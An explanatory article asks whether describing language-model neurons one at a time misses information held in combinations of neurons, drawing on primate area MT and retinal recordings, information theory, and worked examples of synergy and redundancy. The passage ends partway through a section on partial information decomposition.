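# Do single-neuron explanations of language models miss information held in combinations of neurons?

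## Neurons and activations in brains and language models

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given some text. Researchers often explain such a model by describing its neurons one at a time, an approach called single-unit interpretability. For example, one neuron responds to terms from reinforcement learning, and another to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". This approach may miss information that neurons hold only in combination. The concern comes partly from neuroscience. *Combinatorial coding in neural populations* (2008) reports that in recordings from MT, a visual area of the primate brain, the pattern of which cells fired held up to twice as much information about motion as the total number of spikes. This result raises the question for language models but doesn't answer it, partly because it compares patterns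 with spike totals rather than groups of cells with single cells.

### Spikes, firing rates and area MT

A nerve cell signals to other cells with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A cell's spikes look much alike, so only their number and timing can vary. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, usually averaged over many showings of the same stimulus. A cell's tuning curve for one property of the stimulus plots its average firing rate as an experimenter changes that property step by step.

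In a made-up example, a cell fires 60 spikes per second when dots on a screen drift to the right, 30 when they drift up and to the right, and 5 when they drift to the left. Its tuning curve for direction peaks at rightward motion and falls off on both sides, so the cell also fires about 30 spikes per second when the dots drift down and to the right. The two diagonal directions therefore can't be distinguished from this cell's firing rate alone. The curve also shows only the average response, because the number of spikes varies somewhat each time the same stimulus is shown.

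Most cells in the middle temporal area of the visual cortex (MT, also called V5) have tuning curves of this kind for the direction of motion. Damage to MT can leave a person unable to see movement, though stationary objects still look normal.

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades over whether to describe cells individually or as populations. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes both traditions. The single-cell tradition draws on cells with clear preferences, such as cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges at a certain orientation, or cells in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person. The population tradition draws on cells like those in the frontal lobes of macaques, many of which respond to several task variables at once and change their tuning with the context.

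### The neuron in a transformer layer

The word "neuron" came over from biology, but in a language model it names a number in a calculation. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them on. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with normalization steps left out, as a plain sum:

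residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The neurons are inside the MLP block. Call the incoming vector x. In the original design, neuron i has a vector of input weights v_i, a constant b_i and an output vector w_i, and the block does the following:

a_i = σ(v_i · x + b_i)

MLP output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n (plus a constant vector)

The product v_i · x measures how far the incoming vector points along the neuron's input weights. The function σ is the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result a_i is the neuron's activation on that token. A neuron with activation 3 and output vector (1, 0, −2) adds (3, 0, −6) to the residual stream, and a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing. "Activation" is also the usual word for the whole vector of these numbers.

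Many recent models use a gated version. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, define its neuron as a_i = σ(g_i) u_i, where g_i and u_i come from two separate sets of input weights. This activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so one neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, found a neuron whose activations are most negative in passages about the Pacific Northwest and most positive in passages with phrases like "east coast". That model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

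### Why MLP neurons are natural units

Any vector can be written in many coordinate systems, so studying one particular set of coordinates needs a justification. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a network that only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. Rotating the vector between the two multiplications and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix leaves the output unchanged, so the coordinates of that vector are arbitrary.

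An elementwise nonlinearity between the two matrices removes this freedom. Suppose the middle vector is (1, −1). ReLU turns it into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the coordinate system. Researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind, but warns that the features a network represents often don't line up with them.

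The residual stream has no such operation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it through matrices that could be adjusted to compensate for a change of coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an idealized network, a change of residual coordinates can leave the network's function intact even though no single new coordinate corresponds to any old one.

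In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 residual coordinates, out of 1,280, with extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should instead spread thinly over all of them. They ruled out the normalization step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and were left suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it by ordinary gradient descent, and rotating back gives the same model as training without the rotation, whereas doing this with Adam gives a different model. The extreme coordinates seem to be a side effect, since they vanished from the residual stream when Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with random rotations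 around it, and the models performed just as well.

De Varda and colleagues have since measured how special residual coordinates are. They took pairs of independently trained models, matched each coordinate of one to the single best-correlated coordinate of the other, and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but real, since it appeared in every pair. The best rotation they could find matched far better than the model's own coordinates.

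The choice of coordinates also matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. The set was about 100 times smaller with MLP activations than with coordinates of the MLP output, which the same block computes from those activations with one matrix multiplication. Some authors, including de Varda and colleagues, also call residual coordinates neurons, but a negative result about residual coordinates is only weak evidence about MLP neurons.

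### How researchers describe a single neuron

Neuron descriptions are usually written from examples of text that activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B over a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. For each neuron, they gave a second language model 10 to 20 of these passages, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and had it write several candidate descriptions.

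To test each candidate, a third model, the simulator, received only the description and some new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no linear relation. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" sounded plausible but scored 0.01, while a list of fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

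For a sample of neurons that the researchers also described by hand, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to only about 37 percent of the variance in a neuron's activations, so a typical description leaves out much about its own neuron, even before considering combinations. The test is also lenient, since it uses 20 top-activating passages for every 5 random ones and barely covers the middle of the range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons look easy to interpret at their highest activations but much less so over the full range, where many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

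Prediction concerns what activates a neuron. To learn how the neuron affects the model's output, researchers ablate it, which means they fix its activation and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets a_i to 0, which removes the term a_i w_i from the sum above. Mean ablation sets a_i to its average over a body of text. Arora and colleagues prefer mean ablation for their main tests because zero ablation may put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces.

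A description can correctly predict when a neuron activates without identifying the neuron's effect on the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep a count of sentences, and the same passages would activate it in either case. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested those descriptions more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

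Methods have improved since. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows a neuron to have several descriptions. It splits a first draft description into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and rewrites each description over several rounds, using the prediction score as feedback. On three open models, it found between two and six meanings per neuron on average, with scores from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model and layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead splits the neuron's weights into directions that each favor a small set of words. Descriptions built from these directions won two to three times as often as those from strong baselines, including one based on top-activating texts.

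Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to the macaque brain in *Letting the neural code speak*. They wrote descriptions of cells in two visual areas, V1 and V4, and generated new images from those descriptions. For 96.1 percent of V4 cells, images meant to excite the cell produced responses above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images. These responses came from computer models of the cells, and the study did not include MT.

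### Probes and bits

To describe a neuron, researchers start from the neuron and look for its meaning. To build a probe, they instead pick a variable, such as whether a word is a noun, and train a small classifier or regression to predict it from the model's activations. The most common probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and compare the sum with a threshold. A probe can use one neuron, a handful, or a whole layer, so it is well suited to comparing single neurons with groups.

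An accurate probe does not by itself show that any neuron responds mainly to the variable. Shabalin and Piotrowski used probes to pick out neurons that could detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The neurons averaged 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each neuron's strongest activations were almost never on the phrase it was chosen to detect.

Probe accuracy depends on the kind of probe. Information theory offers a measure that does not. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

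H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so its entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a friend looks at the coin and reports the result, but is wrong one time in ten, equally often for heads and tails. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 of the full bit. The "twice as much information" in the MT result is the information in the pattern of spikes divided by the information in the total number of spikes.

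Mutual information captures every statistical relation between two variables, including relations that a linear probe cannot express, but calculating it directly takes a lot of data. A researcher has to estimate how often each joint pattern occurs, and the number of patterns doubles with every cell that can be on or off. Ten cells have 1,024 patterns, and twenty have more than a million. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and their activations are not limited to on or off, so a direct calculation is infeasible and researchers mostly use probes instead.

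## What recordings from area MT showed

Researchers can calculate information directly for a small group of brain cells if they treat each cell's response as either on or off. Leslie Osborne, Stephanie Palmer, Stephen Lisberger and William Bialek did this for area MT in *Combinatorial coding in neural populations*. They compared two ways of reading the whole group of cells over the same few milliseconds. One kept the pattern of which cells fired, and the other kept only the total number of spikes.

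The study questioned the common assumption that the brain averages over neighboring cells in the cortex to reduce noise, as the similar tuning of many such cells suggests. If these cells were interchangeable, their total activity would hold all the information in their pattern of activity. The researchers also doubted that the brain could read firing rates, because these are averages over many showings, while an animal sees a given movement once and often has to react quickly. Smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving target, depends on MT and uses motion analyzed over a window of about 25 ms, in which one cell fires only a few spikes.

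### Building a population from single cells

The recordings came from an earlier paper by Osborne, Bialek and Lisberger, *Time Course of Information about Motion Direction in Visual Area MT* (2004). They recorded one cell at a time in three anesthetized macaques, and the later analysis used 36 of those cells. On each trial, a field of random dots appeared, stayed still for 256 ms, moved for 256 ms at the cell's preferred speed, and then stopped. A typical experiment had 13 directions, covering 90 degrees on either side of the cell's preferred direction in 15-degree steps. Each direction appeared up to 222 times.

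The 2004 analysis found individual cells imprecise. For most cells, spikes could reliably distinguish two directions only when the directions differed by more than 30 degrees on average. Counting spikes for longer added little information. The count carried 80 percent of its maximum information about direction within the first 100 ms, mostly because a cell's firing drifted up or down for longer than that, so later spikes repeated the same error. The researchers concluded that the brain must combine many MT cells to steer the eyes as accurately as it does.

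For the 2008 paper, the team assembled artificial populations from these separate recordings. They cut each cell's response into 8 ms windows and marked each window 1 if it contained a spike and 0 if it didn't. This discarded little information, since fewer than 10 percent of the windows with any spike had more than one. They also shifted each cell's directions so that all the preferred directions lined up. Then, for a given direction and a given moment after the motion began, they picked one trial at random for each cell and wrote the cells' digits in a row to form a word. With five cells, the word 01010 means the second and fourth cells fired and the others were silent. They repeated the draw many times to estimate how often each word occurs.

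Lining up the cells makes the test of pooling fair, because they then all prefer the same direction, and their tuning curves have similar widths. Adding up the responses of cells with opposite preferences would blur the direction. The random draws are a more serious departure from a real brain. Each digit comes from a different recording session, so the cells in the artificial population vary independently from trial to trial, unlike real neighboring cells.

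### Words against pooled counts

The information in the words is their mutual information with the stimulus. Write w for the word, θ for the direction of motion, t for the time since the motion began, T for the number of time windows, and H for entropy. Then

I(words) = H(w) − (1 / 13T) Σ H(w | θ, t)

where the sum runs over all 13 directions and all T windows. For the pooled count n, the researchers added up the probabilities of all words with the same number of spikes and repeated the calculation:

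P(n) = Σ P(w), over all words with n spikes

I(counts) = H(n) − (1 / 13T) Σ H(n | θ, t)

Sixteen cells can produce 65,536 different words but only 17 different counts. The word determines the count, so the words can never carry less information than the counts, and the experiment could only show how large the difference is.

The information in words grew with the number of cells and passed 1 bit at 16 cells, while the information in pooled counts stayed below 1 bit even with all 36. For groups of about 20 cells, Osborne and colleagues found that words carried more than twice as much information as pooled counts, which their abstract rounds to twice as much. For groups above 16 cells, they had too few samples to count words directly, so they computed the word probabilities from each cell's measured firing rate. The two methods agreed for smaller groups, where they could use both.

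The absolute amounts of information are small in both cases. The 256 ms of motion contain 32 windows, and with 13 directions that makes about 416 combinations of direction and time. Identifying one exactly would take 8.7 bits, and a single 8 ms word from 16 cells supplies a little over one bit.

The stimulus in these formulas combines a direction and a time. A word can therefore be informative by narrowing down either the direction or how long ago the motion started. The paper gives no separate ratio for direction alone, so "twice as much information about motion" does not mean that the pattern identifies the direction twice as well.

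A made-up case with two cells shows how counting spikes can lose information. Suppose one cell always fires just after the motion begins and never later, while the other does the reverse. The total is one spike at either time, so the pooled count carries no information about the time. The words 10 and 01 carry a full bit, but so does each cell on its own, because its spike or silence separates early from late. Adding the cells together therefore destroys information that a researcher would have found in full by describing them one at a time.

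Pooled counts also did poorly at a simpler task, estimating the cells' own firing rate. Textbook intuition holds that when spikes occur at random at some rate (a Poisson process), the number of spikes in a window is all one needs to estimate that rate. Osborne and colleagues showed that this holds only if the rate is constant. Suppose that the rate r(t) changes during a window of length T, and that spikes arrive at times t₁ to tₙ. Apart from a factor for how common each average rate is, the probability that the average rate was r̄ is proportional to

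exp(−T r̄) ⟨r(t₁) r(t₂) … r(tₙ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the rate curves the cell produces with the same mean r̄. The product inside them depends on the spike times if the rate changes, but is just r̄ⁿ if the rate is constant. In the MT recordings, the timing of spikes within a window shifted the best estimate of the rate by about 25 percent.

Pooling the spikes of all 36 cells over 24 ms gave much less than 2 bits about the group's average rate, and even 2 bits can distinguish only four levels. The pursuit eye movements that MT drives carry roughly 12 bits about the target's motion. The researchers accept that the brain probably pools over far more than 36 cells, so these figures show the limits of small pools but not how well a very large one would do.

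### Where the extra information came from

The cells had similar direction tuning once Osborne and colleagues scaled each cell's curve to its peak. But some cells fired much more than others overall, and their firing rates rose and fell quite differently after the motion began. The researchers built groups of 10 model cells in which they could remove either difference, to find out which one mattered.

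In one set of groups, the researchers kept each cell's own time course but rescaled it so that the cell's average response to every direction matched that of a randomly chosen template cell. The words in these groups had the same advantage over counts as the words built from the real spikes. In another set, each cell kept its own average response to every direction but had the template's time course, and about half of the advantage disappeared. When all 10 cells had the same time course and the same tuning, the words had no advantage over counts.

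Differences in time course alone can produce the whole gap, and differences in overall responsiveness alone can produce about half of it. The two contributions overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Responsiveness matters because a spike from a cell that rarely fires is stronger evidence than a spike from one that fires often, and a pooled count weights both equally.

Words helped most just after the motion began, when the cells' time courses differed most. This fits the made-up example above, in which the cells differ only in when they fire, and suggests that much of the information lost in the count is about timing, although words also helped with direction. In one group of nine cells, the researchers mapped which directions and times were likely when exactly one cell had fired. Knowing only the count left a wide ring of possibilities, because a spike could come from motion in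 the preferred direction at one moment or from a quite different direction at another. Knowing which cell had fired reduced the ring to a fairly narrow region that was different for each cell.

### What the silent cells add

Most windows contained zero, one or two spikes, and the advantage of words over counts came mainly from windows with few spikes, even in groups of 16 cells. Windows with a single spike supplied most of the extra information. In such a window, nearly all of the word is zeros. The only informative part may be which cell fired, in which case a description of that cell would be enough. Alternatively, the silence of the other cells may change what the spike means.

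Osborne and colleagues tested this on the group of nine. They took all the windows in which the first cell fired and the other eight were silent, and mapped the likely directions and times. Then they dropped the requirement of silence one cell at a time, until only the first cell's spike was required. The region of likely stimuli grew until it covered tens of degrees and hundreds of milliseconds. The full word carried 0.71 bits and the spike alone 0.44 bits. The region for the spike alone barely overlapped the region for the full word, so someone who saw only the spike would have guessed the wrong part of the stimulus range.

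These figures describe one particular event, whereas the earlier totals were averages over all words. The measure comes from Brenner, Strong and colleagues (2000), in *Synergy in a Neural Code*, who used it on a motion-sensitive cell in the fly. If r(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t and r̄ is its average rate, the event carries

I = average over t of (r(t) / r̄) log₂ (r(t) / r̄)

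An event carries 0 bits if it occurs equally often at all times, and 1 bit if it occurs equally often throughout half of the times and never in the other half. Both 0.71 and 0.44 bits are modest by this standard.

Synergy is then what the whole word carries minus the sum of what each spike and each silence carries alone:

I(synergy) = I(word) − Σ I(nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the digit of cell i. Suppose there are eight equally likely moments, and cell A fires at moments 1 and 2 while cell B fires only at moment 2. A spike from A narrows the eight possibilities to two, so it carries 2 bits. Silence in B rules out one of the eight, so it carries 0.19 bits. Together they leave only moment 1, which makes 3 bits, so the synergy is 3 − 2 − 0.19 = 0.81 bits. B's silence carries only 0.19 bits by itself but adds 1 bit to A's spike, because it rules out one of the two remaining moments.

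In groups of 10 MT cells, about 30 percent of the one-spike words had significant synergy of this kind. In groups of 16, more than 60 percent did. This part of the study is the closest to the worry about single-unit interpretability because it compares a combination with its separate parts, but it is narrower than the headline result. The percentages are shares of one-spike words, not of the total information, and other words may carry less than the sum of their parts. The 0.71 and 0.44 bits come from one word in one group of cells. As the researchers note, they did not look for evidence that the brain uses these patterns.

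### Adding the correlations back

Cells recorded together tend to fluctuate together. On a trial where one fires more than usual, its neighbors often do as well. Such fluctuations limit the benefit of pooling, since averaging removes only noise that differs from cell to cell. The artificial MT populations had no shared fluctuations, so Osborne and colleagues added some with a model:

P(w | t) = (1 / Z) exp( Σ φᵢ nᵢ + (J / 2) Σ nᵢ nⱼ )

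The second sum runs over all pairs of different cells, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number J sets how strongly the cells fire together, with J = 0 for independent cells. For each value of J, the researchers adjusted the φᵢ at every moment so that each cell kept its measured firing rate. For a given average correlation, this model is as random as possible. They chose it because more elaborate correlations could have favored words from the start.

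Measured correlations between MT cells are usually 0.1 to 0.2. Positive correlations reduced the information in pooled counts, while the information in words fell slightly at first and then recovered as the correlations grew stronger. Across the whole range of correlations, the advantage of words over pooled counts was at least about as large as for independent cells.

The model shows that the gap doesn't depend on independence, but only for one simple kind of correlation, because it uses the same J for every pair. In real tissue, the correlations vary from pair to pair. In *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018) found that correlations were higher between cells that are closer together and between cells with similar preferred directions, though neither relation was strong.

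### Recording many MT cells at once

Chaplin and colleagues made the simultaneous recordings that the earlier study lacked. They placed 32-electrode arrays in MT and the neighboring motion area MST of five anesthetized marmosets, and recorded 17 populations of 4 to 27 units. Only 12 percent of the units were single cells, and the rest were multi-units, which combine the spikes of several cells near one electrode.

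The animals saw dots moving left or right. The researchers varied the coherence, the share of dots that move together while the others jump about at random. For each population, they trained a linear decoder to tell left from right and defined its threshold as the coherence at which it was correct 82 percent of the time, so a lower threshold is better. The decoder gives each unit its own weight, so this is joint decoding rather than a pooled count.

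In all 17 populations, the decoder that used every unit had a lower threshold than the best single unit, by a median of 17 percentage points of coherence. The 2008 study did not include this comparison. The best unit's threshold still predicted its population's threshold, with a rank correlation of 0.9, while the number of units in a population did not predict it significantly.

Correlations made much less difference. Chaplin and colleagues removed them by shuffling the trials separately for each unit, so that the spike rates decoded together came from different showings of the same stimulus. The median threshold improved by 2.7 points, so the natural correlations had been slightly harmful. They also trained a decoder on shuffled trials and tested it on the real ones. This decoder could not learn the correlations, and its median threshold was 1.6 points worse than that of a decoder trained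 on real trials. This loss was not significant in any single population. Most of the benefit of the group therefore came from weighting its units separately and adding them up, and very little came from using the correlations between them.

Other simultaneous recordings gave similar results. *A simple linear readout of MT supports motion direction-discrimination performance* (2020) compared several decoders on small ensembles of MT cells. For coarse judgments of direction, a decoder that ignored the correlations did as well as the optimal one, and simple linear decoders could match the animals' performance. This may not hold for fine judgments, because telling apart two directions a few degrees from each other is harder than telling left from right. *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control* explains that, in theory, correlations can help or hurt depending on the cells' tuning,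 which cells share noise, and the decoder. In a model of MT where shared noise depends only on how similar two cells' preferred speeds are, an optimal decoder can average the noise out. Each further source of shared noise makes that less likely.

However, a single weighted sum does not capture all the information in the group. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* analyzed ensembles of MT cells in animals that had to report what they saw. One weighted sum of the cells described the response to the motion well. A different sum tracked the choice the animal went on to make, and the two sets of weights were only weakly correlated (0.15). Cells that were sensitive to the motion had large weights in the first sum, but their sensitivity had almost no relation to their weight in the second, so ranking cells by how well they signal motion would have revealed little about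 which ones carried the choice.

None of this tests the 2008 result directly. Chaplin and colleagues, for example, used each unit's spike rate over 600 ms, 75 times as long as the window that defines a word. A single rate leaves out differences in how the response changes over time, which are the main source of the advantage of words.

### Spikes and silence in the retina

Simultaneous recordings from the retina give better support for the finding about silence. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) recorded ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve, in pieces of retina. They recorded 369 cells from five salamander retinas and 61 from four guinea pig retinas while showing the retinas artificial patterns and woodland movies. Each movie clip lasted 20 to 30 seconds and ran 100 to 150 times. They used the same measure of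 information per event as the MT study, but compared each response pattern with the sum of its parts and did not consider pooled counts.

In the salamander, a synchronous pair of spikes from two cells almost always carried less information about the movie than the sum of what each spike carried alone, so the two were redundant. A single spike carried 3.6 bits on average, and a synchronous pair carried 5.3. For cells less than 200 micrometers apart, the pair fell short of the sum by an average of 1.1 bits.

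By contrast, a spike in one cell and silence in another often carried more information together than separately, an effect called synergy. Silence in one cell for 20 ms carried only 0.011 bits by itself. For every cell, Schneidman and colleagues could find a partner that produced this synergy. With one cell firing and three silent, the synergy averaged 0.50 bits in the salamander and 0.23 bits in the guinea pig, and in some cases it exceeded 2 bits.

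The mechanism is the same as in the example of cells A and B. The silent cell would have fired for some of the stimuli that excite the other cell, so its silence rules those out. This requires cells that are similar but not the same. When the two cells were nearly identical in type, silence in one thinned out all of the other's spikes equally, and the synergy was close to zero. Cells of very different types, such as one that responds to light coming on and one that responds to light going off, also showed no synergy, because their responses were largely unrelated. Silence may be more informative elsewhere. In the auditory pathway below the cortex, *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* found that a cell's silence by itself was good evidence that no tone had recently been in the range the cell responds to.

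The retinal synergy does not depend on shared noise. Schneidman and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where each cell's probability of firing depends only on how well the stimulus matches the cell's preferred one. Given the stimulus, the model cells are independent, like the cells in the artificial MT populations. Almost all pairs with moderately different preferences showed synergy when one cell spiked and the other stayed silent.

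These results also explain why earlier work found so little synergy. Studies of the retina and several areas of the cortex had averaged over all the firing patterns of a pair of cells, and typically found mild redundancy. In the retina, the redundancy of synchronous spikes partly cancels the synergy of combinations of spikes and silence in that average.

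## Three ways of losing information held by a group of neurons

The MT study compared patterns of spikes with totals, whereas the retinal study compared patterns with their separate parts. A large gap in one comparison does not imply a gap in the other, because a group's information can be lost in three ways. A pooling loss occurs when a researcher adds up the units' responses without keeping track of which unit produced each one. A single-unit loss occurs when a researcher reads one unit and ignores the rest. A linear-readout loss occurs when a researcher combines the units only by a weighted sum, although the variable depends on how they interact.

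The MT study measured a pooling loss. Single-unit interpretability risks a single-unit loss, and a linear probe on a whole layer risks only a linear-readout loss. Two examples small enough to work out by hand show how much these three losses can differ.

### Two cells with opposite preferences

Suppose that dots drift left or right with equal probability. During leftward motion, cell 1 fires with probability 0.9 and cell 2 with probability 0.1, and during rightward motion the probabilities swap. Given the direction, the cells are independent, so the probability of each word is the product of the two cells' separate probabilities:

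| Word | Probability if left | Probability if right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For both directions, the pooled count is 1 with probability 0.82, and 0 or 2 with probability 0.09 each, so it carries 0 bits about the direction. Each cell alone indicates the wrong direction one time in ten, so it carries 0.53 bits.

The whole word does better than either. With probability 0.18 it is 11 or 00, which reveals nothing. Otherwise it points to the correct direction with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. The information in the word is therefore

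I(word) = 0.82 × (1 − 0.095) = 0.74 bits

The pooling loss is all 0.74 bits, and the single-unit loss is 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits. Yet the two cells' separate contributions add up to 1.06 bits, more than the word carries and more than the 1 bit there is to know, because the cells carry some of the same information.

The ratio of word information to count information is infinite here, although the cells together carry no more information than the sum of what each carries alone. A ratio of two, as in MT, is therefore not evidence that the information exists only in combinations. Someone who described each cell separately, including how reliably it fires for each direction, could multiply the probabilities and reconstruct the whole table, so the single-unit loss comes from stopping at one cell rather than from describing the cells separately.

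### Exclusive-or

In the second example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whatever value x₁ takes, y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so x₁ carries 0 bits about y, and so does x₂. Both together determine y and carry 1 bit. Looking at each unit alone therefore misses all the information about y. Unlike in the first example, adding up the separate contributions doesn't recover it, because both are zero.

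A linear threshold can't compute y either. Such a rule answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some number c, and 0 otherwise. To be right in all four cases it would have to satisfy

0 ≤ c, w₁ > c, w₂ > c, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ c

The second and third conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2c. Because c isn't negative, 2c is at least c, so w₁ + w₂ > c, which contradicts the last condition. The same argument with the inequality signs reversed rules out the opposite kind of threshold. A threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. That answer carries 0.31 bits of information about y.

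Pooling, however, keeps the full bit of information here, because the count x₁ + x₂ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 or 2 when they match. In the first example, the pooling loss was total and the single-unit loss was modest, whereas here the single-unit loss is total.

The count is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. It fails only when it is read with a threshold, because the middle value means one thing and the two outer values mean the other. With weights 1 and 2, the sum takes a different value for each of the four words. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard a number is to interpret, so it can't detect a linear-readout loss in the sum itself. Detecting that loss requires comparing the performance of a linear probe with that of a more flexible one.

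### Synergy and redundancy

The formula for the synergy of a single word has a counterpart that averages over all words. For a variable S and two units with responses R₁ and R₂, it is

Syn = I(S; R₁, R₂) − I(S; R₁) − I(S; R₂)

If it is positive, researchers call the units synergistic, and if it is negative, redundant. In bits, the two examples compare as follows:

| | Opposite cells | Exclusive-or |
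|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | 0 | 1 |
| Either unit alone | 0.53 | 0 |
| Both units, added separately | 1.06 | 0 |
| Both units together | 0.74 | 1 |
| Synergy | −0.32 | +1 |

*Synergy in a Neural Code* rewrites the definition in a form that reveals where synergy comes from. The information that S and R₁ together carry about R₂ can be split up in two orders:

I(R₂; R₁) + I(R₂; S | R₁) = I(R₂; S) + I(R₂; R₁ | S)

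The synergy is what R₂ adds once R₁ is known, minus what R₂ carries alone, or I(R₂; S | R₁) − I(R₂; S). Rearranging the line above turns this into

Syn = I(R₁; R₂ | S) − I(R₁; R₂)

Neither term can be negative. The first measures how much the units depend on each other when S is fixed, and it can only add synergy. The second measures how well one unit predicts the other when S varies, and it can only add redundancy. With exclusive-or, the two bits are unrelated overall, but each determines the other once y is fixed, so the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1. The opposite cells are unrelated once the direction is fixed. When it varies, they predict each other because one tends to fire when the other doesn't, so their synergy is 0 − 0.32 = −0.32.

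The same paper measured synergy between successive spikes of a motion-sensitive cell in a blowfly. A single spike carried 1.53 bits about the moving pattern. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart carried up to 130 percent more information than two separate spikes would, while pairs with somewhat longer gaps were redundant by 10 to 20 percent. Spikes more than 30 to 40 ms apart contributed independently. The synergy in the close pairs came from the first term in the formula. When the same motion was repeated, two neighboring spikes shifted earlier or later together, so the gap between them was much more reliable than the timing of either spike.

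### One pattern and the average over patterns

The fly measurement covered only pairs of spikes with a given gap between them, while the table above averages over every pattern of activity the units can produce. In that average, redundant patterns can outweigh synergistic ones, as they did in the retina.

Take again the cells A and B from the discussion of silence in MT, where A fires at moments 1 and 2 out of eight and B only at moment 2. A spike from A with silence from B has a synergy of 0.81 bits. At moment 2, though, both fire. That pattern identifies the moment and carries 3 bits, but B's spike already carries 3 bits alone and A's spike carries 2, so the synergy is −2. At the other six moments both are silent, and the synergy is −0.19. Weighting each pattern by how often it occurs shows that the pair is redundant on average:

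Syn = (1/8)(0.81) + (1/8)(−2) + (6/8)(−0.19) = −0.29 bits

### Splitting information into four parts

Redundancy can also hide synergy, as averaging over patterns does. The simple measure is a difference, so a pair of units with a lot of both synergy and redundancy can score the same as a pair with neither. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a partial information decomposition to separate them. For two units it has four parts: a redundant part that either unit supplies, a unique part for each unit, and a synergistic part available only from both together.

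I(S; R₁) = redundant + unique₁

I(S; R₂) = redundant + unique₂

I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Subtracting the first two lines from the third shows that the simple measure equals the synergistic part minus the redundant part. A negative value therefore means only that redundancy exceeds synergy, as *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out. "Net synergy" is a clearer name for the difference.

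These are three equations with four unknowns, so one part needs a definition of its own. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value s of the variable, they calculate how much each unit reduces the surprise of s on average, take the smaller of these reductions, and average over s:

redundant = Σ p(s) minᵢ I(S = s; Rᵢ)

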